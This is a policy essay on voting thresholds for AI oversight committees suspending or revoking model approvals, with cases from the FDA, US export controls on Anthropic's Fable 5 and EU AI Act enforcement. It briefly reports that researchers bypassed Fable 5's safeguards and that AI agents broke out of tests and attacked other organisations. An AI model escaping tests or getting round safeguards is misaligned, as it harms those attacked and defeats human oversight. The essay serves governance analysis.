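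Automatic substitutes also cover resignations and dismissals. The election commission fell from six members to two, so two substitutes would have been enough to preserve its quorum of four. The example body could easily provide them, because 20 council members do not sit on the committee. But if everyone knows who is next in line, dismissing a member becomes a way to choose her replacement. Drawing the substitute by lot after the vacancy arises makes the outcome uncertain, but someone with the power to keep dismissing members could still repeat the draw until it produced a friendly committee. The founders therefore also need to limit removals.

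After the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, the European Union and other members set up a substitute in 2020, with a pool of ten arbitrators to hear appeals. It binds only the governments that joined, and the United States did not join. A substitute works better if everyone accepts it before they know whose case it will decide.

An oversight body can also delegate some powers in advance. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the labour board, in its first published decision after regaining a quorum, said its regional directors could keep using their delegated powers even if it lost its quorum again. An AI committee could authorise its chief scientist to suspend a model when the committee cannot meet. It should be much more reluctant to delegate approvals, because a company could then gain from keeping the committee short of members.

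The same logic supports a lower quorum for suspending a model than for approving one. Suppose only two of the committee's five members remain, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, about whether a model in use is dangerous. If both must agree to suspend a model, they catch 81 percent of dangerous models and wrongly suspend 1 percent of safe ones. A full committee deciding by three votes would catch 99 percent and wrongly suspend 0.9 percent. If either member could act alone, they would also catch 99 percent but wrongly suspend 19 percent of safe models. Letting two members suspend a model together is therefore much better than leaving the committee unable to suspend any, and approvals could still require three votes.

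A rule that lets two members suspend a model without a quorum should apply only when seats are vacant. Otherwise, members who dislike a model could stay away and leave two allies to suspend it. The rule must also cover long vacancies. If a suspension expires after 30 days, the developer can wait for the model to return. If it lasts until the committee has a quorum again, whoever controls appointments can keep a rival's model off the market by leaving seats empty. An outside arbitrator could decide the case after 30 days, provided the founders chose the arbitrator before any dispute began.

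## How many votes it should take to withdraw an approval

When a suspension ends, someone must decide whether the model goes back into use. Founders may want a final withdrawal to require more votes than the original approval, since customers now rely on the model. But a higher threshold can keep in use a model that the committee would no longer approve.

### Models that could not win approval again

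Suppose the committee of five needs three votes to approve a model and four to revoke the approval. It approves a model by three votes to two, and a year later one of the three changes her mind after reports of misuse. Three members now want to revoke the approval, but they are one vote short, so the model stays in use even though the committee would refuse an identical model from a rival.

In a body of n members, let approval take a votes and revocation r votes. If everyone votes, a new model needs a supporters, while an approved one stays in use as long as n − r + 1 members support it. The two numbers are equal only if r = n − a + 1, which is the blocking minority for an approval. To treat old and new models alike, then, revoking an approval must take exactly as many votes as blocking one:

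| Votes needed to approve | Votes to revoke that treat old and new models alike | If revoking takes as many votes as approving, an old model stays but a new one fails with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No such case |
| 4 | 2 | 2 or 3 supporters |
| 5 | 1 | 1 to 4 supporters |

Equal thresholds therefore close the gap only under simple majority. Setting the revocation threshold below the matching number causes the opposite problem. If a five-member body requires three votes to approve and two to revoke, three members can approve a model on Monday and the other two can revoke the approval on Tuesday, without anyone changing their mind.

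### Four designs for the same model

The founders could avoid the trap with equal thresholds, easier revocation, approvals that expire, or short suspensions that a majority must confirm. Approval takes three votes in every row of this table:

| Rule for withdrawing the model | Three members for it, two against | Two for it, three against |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation takes 4 votes (the trap) | Stays in use | Stays in use |
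| Revocation takes 3 votes | Stays in use | Withdrawn at the next vote |
| Revocation takes 2 votes | Withdrawn, though three members could approve it again | Withdrawn at the next vote |
| Approval expires after a year, and renewal takes 3 votes | Renewed | Lapses when the year ends |
| Two members can suspend it for seven days, and 3 votes make this permanent | Off for up to seven days, then returns | Off at once, and stays off |

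An expiry date makes a model's supporters find the votes to renew its approval, but it works slowly. If approvals expire yearly and a problem starts at a random point in the year, the public waits six months on average for the approval to expire. Quarterly renewals would cut the wait to about six weeks, but a committee with 20 models would then hold 80 renewal votes a year and might stop reading the files. The European Union uses yearly renewal for medicines authorised on incomplete evidence, whose makers must still supply further data. An expiry date also achieves little if someone can extend the approval without the required votes, as the European Commission did with glyphosate in 2022.

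Short suspensions are faster, and two members seem a better number than one or three. Suppose a worrying report arrives. If the model is dangerous, each member recognises this from the early evidence 40 percent of the time. If it is safe, each wrongly sees a danger 10 percent of the time. With independent judgments, the results are:

| Members needed to suspend | Dangerous models suspended | Safe models suspended |
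|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 8% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.9% |

Letting two members suspend a model stops twice as many dangerous models as requiring a majority. It also suspends 8 percent of safe ones, but if each mistaken suspension lasts seven days, the average loss is about 14 hours of use per report. The rules need to prevent the same two members from suspending a model again on the same evidence, or they could keep it off the market week after week.

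If approval takes four votes, the committee could treat a suspended model as a new application, so that the model returns only if four members approve it again. This would hold old and new models to the same voting requirement, but it would give any two members a lasting veto over a product that people already use.

### Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. It used its accelerated approval programme, which allows a drug onto the market on early evidence, on condition that the maker later confirms the benefit. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, failed in 2019. Of the women given the drug, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

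In October 2019, 13 of the FDA's 16 outside advisers said there was no longer substantial evidence that Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, worked. But only nine voted to withdraw it, while seven voted to keep it on sale and require another trial. At least four members therefore voted to keep a drug whose effect they considered unproven. They may have had good reasons. There was no other approved treatment, and most women in the failed trial lived in Russia and Ukraine, where the risk of premature birth was lower than among the drug's American patients. But some members evidently wanted a stronger case for withdrawing a drug than for refusing one, although no rule required it.

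The vote was only advisory. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company used its right to a hearing, held in October 2022. The advisers there voted 14 to one for withdrawal, and the FDA ended the approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it and four years after the trial failed.

A lower voting threshold would not have helped, because a majority of the advisers had already favoured withdrawal in 2019 and more than three years of procedure followed. A higher threshold, such as two thirds, could have made things worse, because the nine votes for withdrawal would have been two short of the required 11.

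Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. A faster withdrawal process replaced the formal hearing. The company still receives notice, can meet the commissioner or a delegate, and can appeal in writing. The public can also comment.

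An AI committee could copy the first of these changes by specifying, when it approves a model, which further tests the developer must complete and by when. It would have less reason to wait as long as the FDA did. The main complaint against Makena was that it did not work, and leaving an ineffective drug on the market for four more years is easier to tolerate than leaving a model that helps attackers in use for that long.

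### Claude Fable 5

The export controls that the American government placed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 took effect much faster. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

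On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it turned both models off for everybody.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Applying either one was a stretch. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of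 cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends the model a question never sees its weights or code, so it is doubtful that the developer has "released" any technology to her. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

No committee voted on the order, and Anthropic had no hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

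On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it removed the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In the letter withdrawing the controls, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

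It is hard to tell whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. But the company was judging its own product. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of such models, but the government has not published the one behind this order.

The order resembles the emergency suspension in the table, but it had no seven-day limit and required no vote. One official both imposed it and decided when it ended. In the offshore oil industry, by contrast, a worker who stops the job does not decide when it restarts. If the order had expired after a week unless a majority of some body confirmed it, the government would at least have had to show its evidence to people who had not made the first decision.

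### The case against easy revocation

Many businesses build AI models into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies could lose service even if all their staff were American, and that switching to another model might require new checks on data handling and customer commitments. Fable 5's customers had used it for three days at most, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for two years would be much more disruptive.

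This is a good reason to plan withdrawals carefully, for example by giving notice or keeping an older model ready as a substitute, but a weaker reason to require a fourth vote. Requiring an extra vote makes every model harder to withdraw, whether or not anyone depends on it, and doesn't reduce the disruption if the fourth member agrees. A committee might still want the higher threshold for a few systems whose sudden loss could itself cause deaths.

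The other objection is that whoever holds the power can abuse it. If two of the five members can revoke an approval, a rival company needs to win over only two, and any two can threaten a withdrawal to get something they want. Governments can also use the threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the administration's voluntary testing scheme. That threat makes the scheme hardly voluntary. The R Street Institute, a think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient.

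Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argues that one narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a widely used product. This objection concerns the standard of evidence, so a committee could address it without changing the number of votes. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would grade a way of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use. A committee could let two members suspend a model only if the weakness is above a certain grade. The committee should choose that grade itself, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

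### Article 93

The European Union does not require approval before a general-purpose AI model is released, so the power to withdraw one afterwards matters more there. Under Article 93 of the AI Act as it stood in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

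Under the article, the Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A recall is a more severe measure, but the article itself requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no date for reviewing it.

Before asking for any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Fable 5 dispute ended in a similar bargain, but the bargain was made in a private letter.

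The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 by early December 2026. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported plans for formal proceedings over incidents that summer in which the two companies' AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

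The Commission may also learn of a danger too late to use the power well, a problem that changing the voting threshold would not fix. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had sometimes found out about incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

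### When revocation cannot work

Lutnick's order took effect within hours because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could have stopped further downloads but not the use of existing copies. A filter like the one that ended the dispute would not have helped either. Ball notes that people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer often cannot monitor what they do.

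Even hosted access is not completely reversible. Harvard Law Review's essay describes distillation, in which users send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Their model still works after the provider turns off the original.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversible choices call for extra caution. They considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits were uncertain and nobody could undo the damage. If better information will arrive later, waiting has value because it leaves the decision-maker free to act on it. This holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

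Suppose nine in ten models of a certain kind are safe. A safe model brings a benefit of 1 in each of the next two years, and a dangerous one does harm of 5 in each year. Tests will show after the first year which kind this model is. The average results are:

| Decision | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never release the model | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 0.8 |
| Wait a year, then publish if the model is safe | 0.9 |
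| Offer hosted access now, and withdraw it after a year if the model is dangerous | 1.3 |

A committee that compares only publishing now with never releasing would vote to publish, and would miss two better choices. But waiting is better only if the committee learns something. If it learned nothing from the tests and published after a year anyway, the result would be only 0.4. Waiting also protects nobody if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

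The committee can set its approval threshold by the same reasoning. Suppose it could end a dangerous hosted model after two months of harm, while published weights would go on causing harm at the same rate for two years. Wrongly approving publication would then be 12 times as bad, so the cost ratio κ would be 12 times as high. If κ rises from 1 to 12, the best threshold in the earlier example rises from three votes to four when the five members judge independently, and from three to five when they share many of their errors (a correlation of 0.5).

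Published weights can also do more good than hosted access, because researchers can study them and small companies can adapt them, so a wrongful refusal does more harm. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. If the extra benefits are moderate, a sensible rule would require three votes for hosted access and four or five for publishing the weights, with a period of hosted use in between to provide the information that justifies waiting.

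### Evidence that could settle the threshold

The most useful figure would be the share of suspensions that later prove justified. This share does not have to be high, and a body whose suspensions all prove justified is probably waiting too long. If a day with a dangerous model in use does 20 times as much harm as a day without a safe one, suspending a model is worthwhile as long as the chance that it is dangerous is above one in 21.

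Founders deciding whether to require two or three members to start a suspension should look only at cases where exactly two members wanted one. If more than one in 21 of the models in those cases proves dangerous, requiring two is better. Founders should use later evidence to judge whether a suspension was justified, because a majority that confirms it may only be deferring to worried colleagues. A body that suspends two models a year would need decades to collect enough cases, so several bodies would have to pool their records.

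The body should also track how long harmful models stay in use by recording, for each one, when the first credible warning arrived, when the members voted and when access ended. A long gap before the vote may mean that too few members were willing to act, and an easier suspension rule could shorten it. If the long gap comes after the vote, as it did with Makena, the body should examine the appeals procedure.

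The cost of false alarms is easier to measure, because customers can report what an interruption cost them and how quickly they found a substitute. Anthropic's customers could provide these figures for the 18 days in June. It is harder to say whether the Fable 5 case was a false alarm until the government publishes its assessment.
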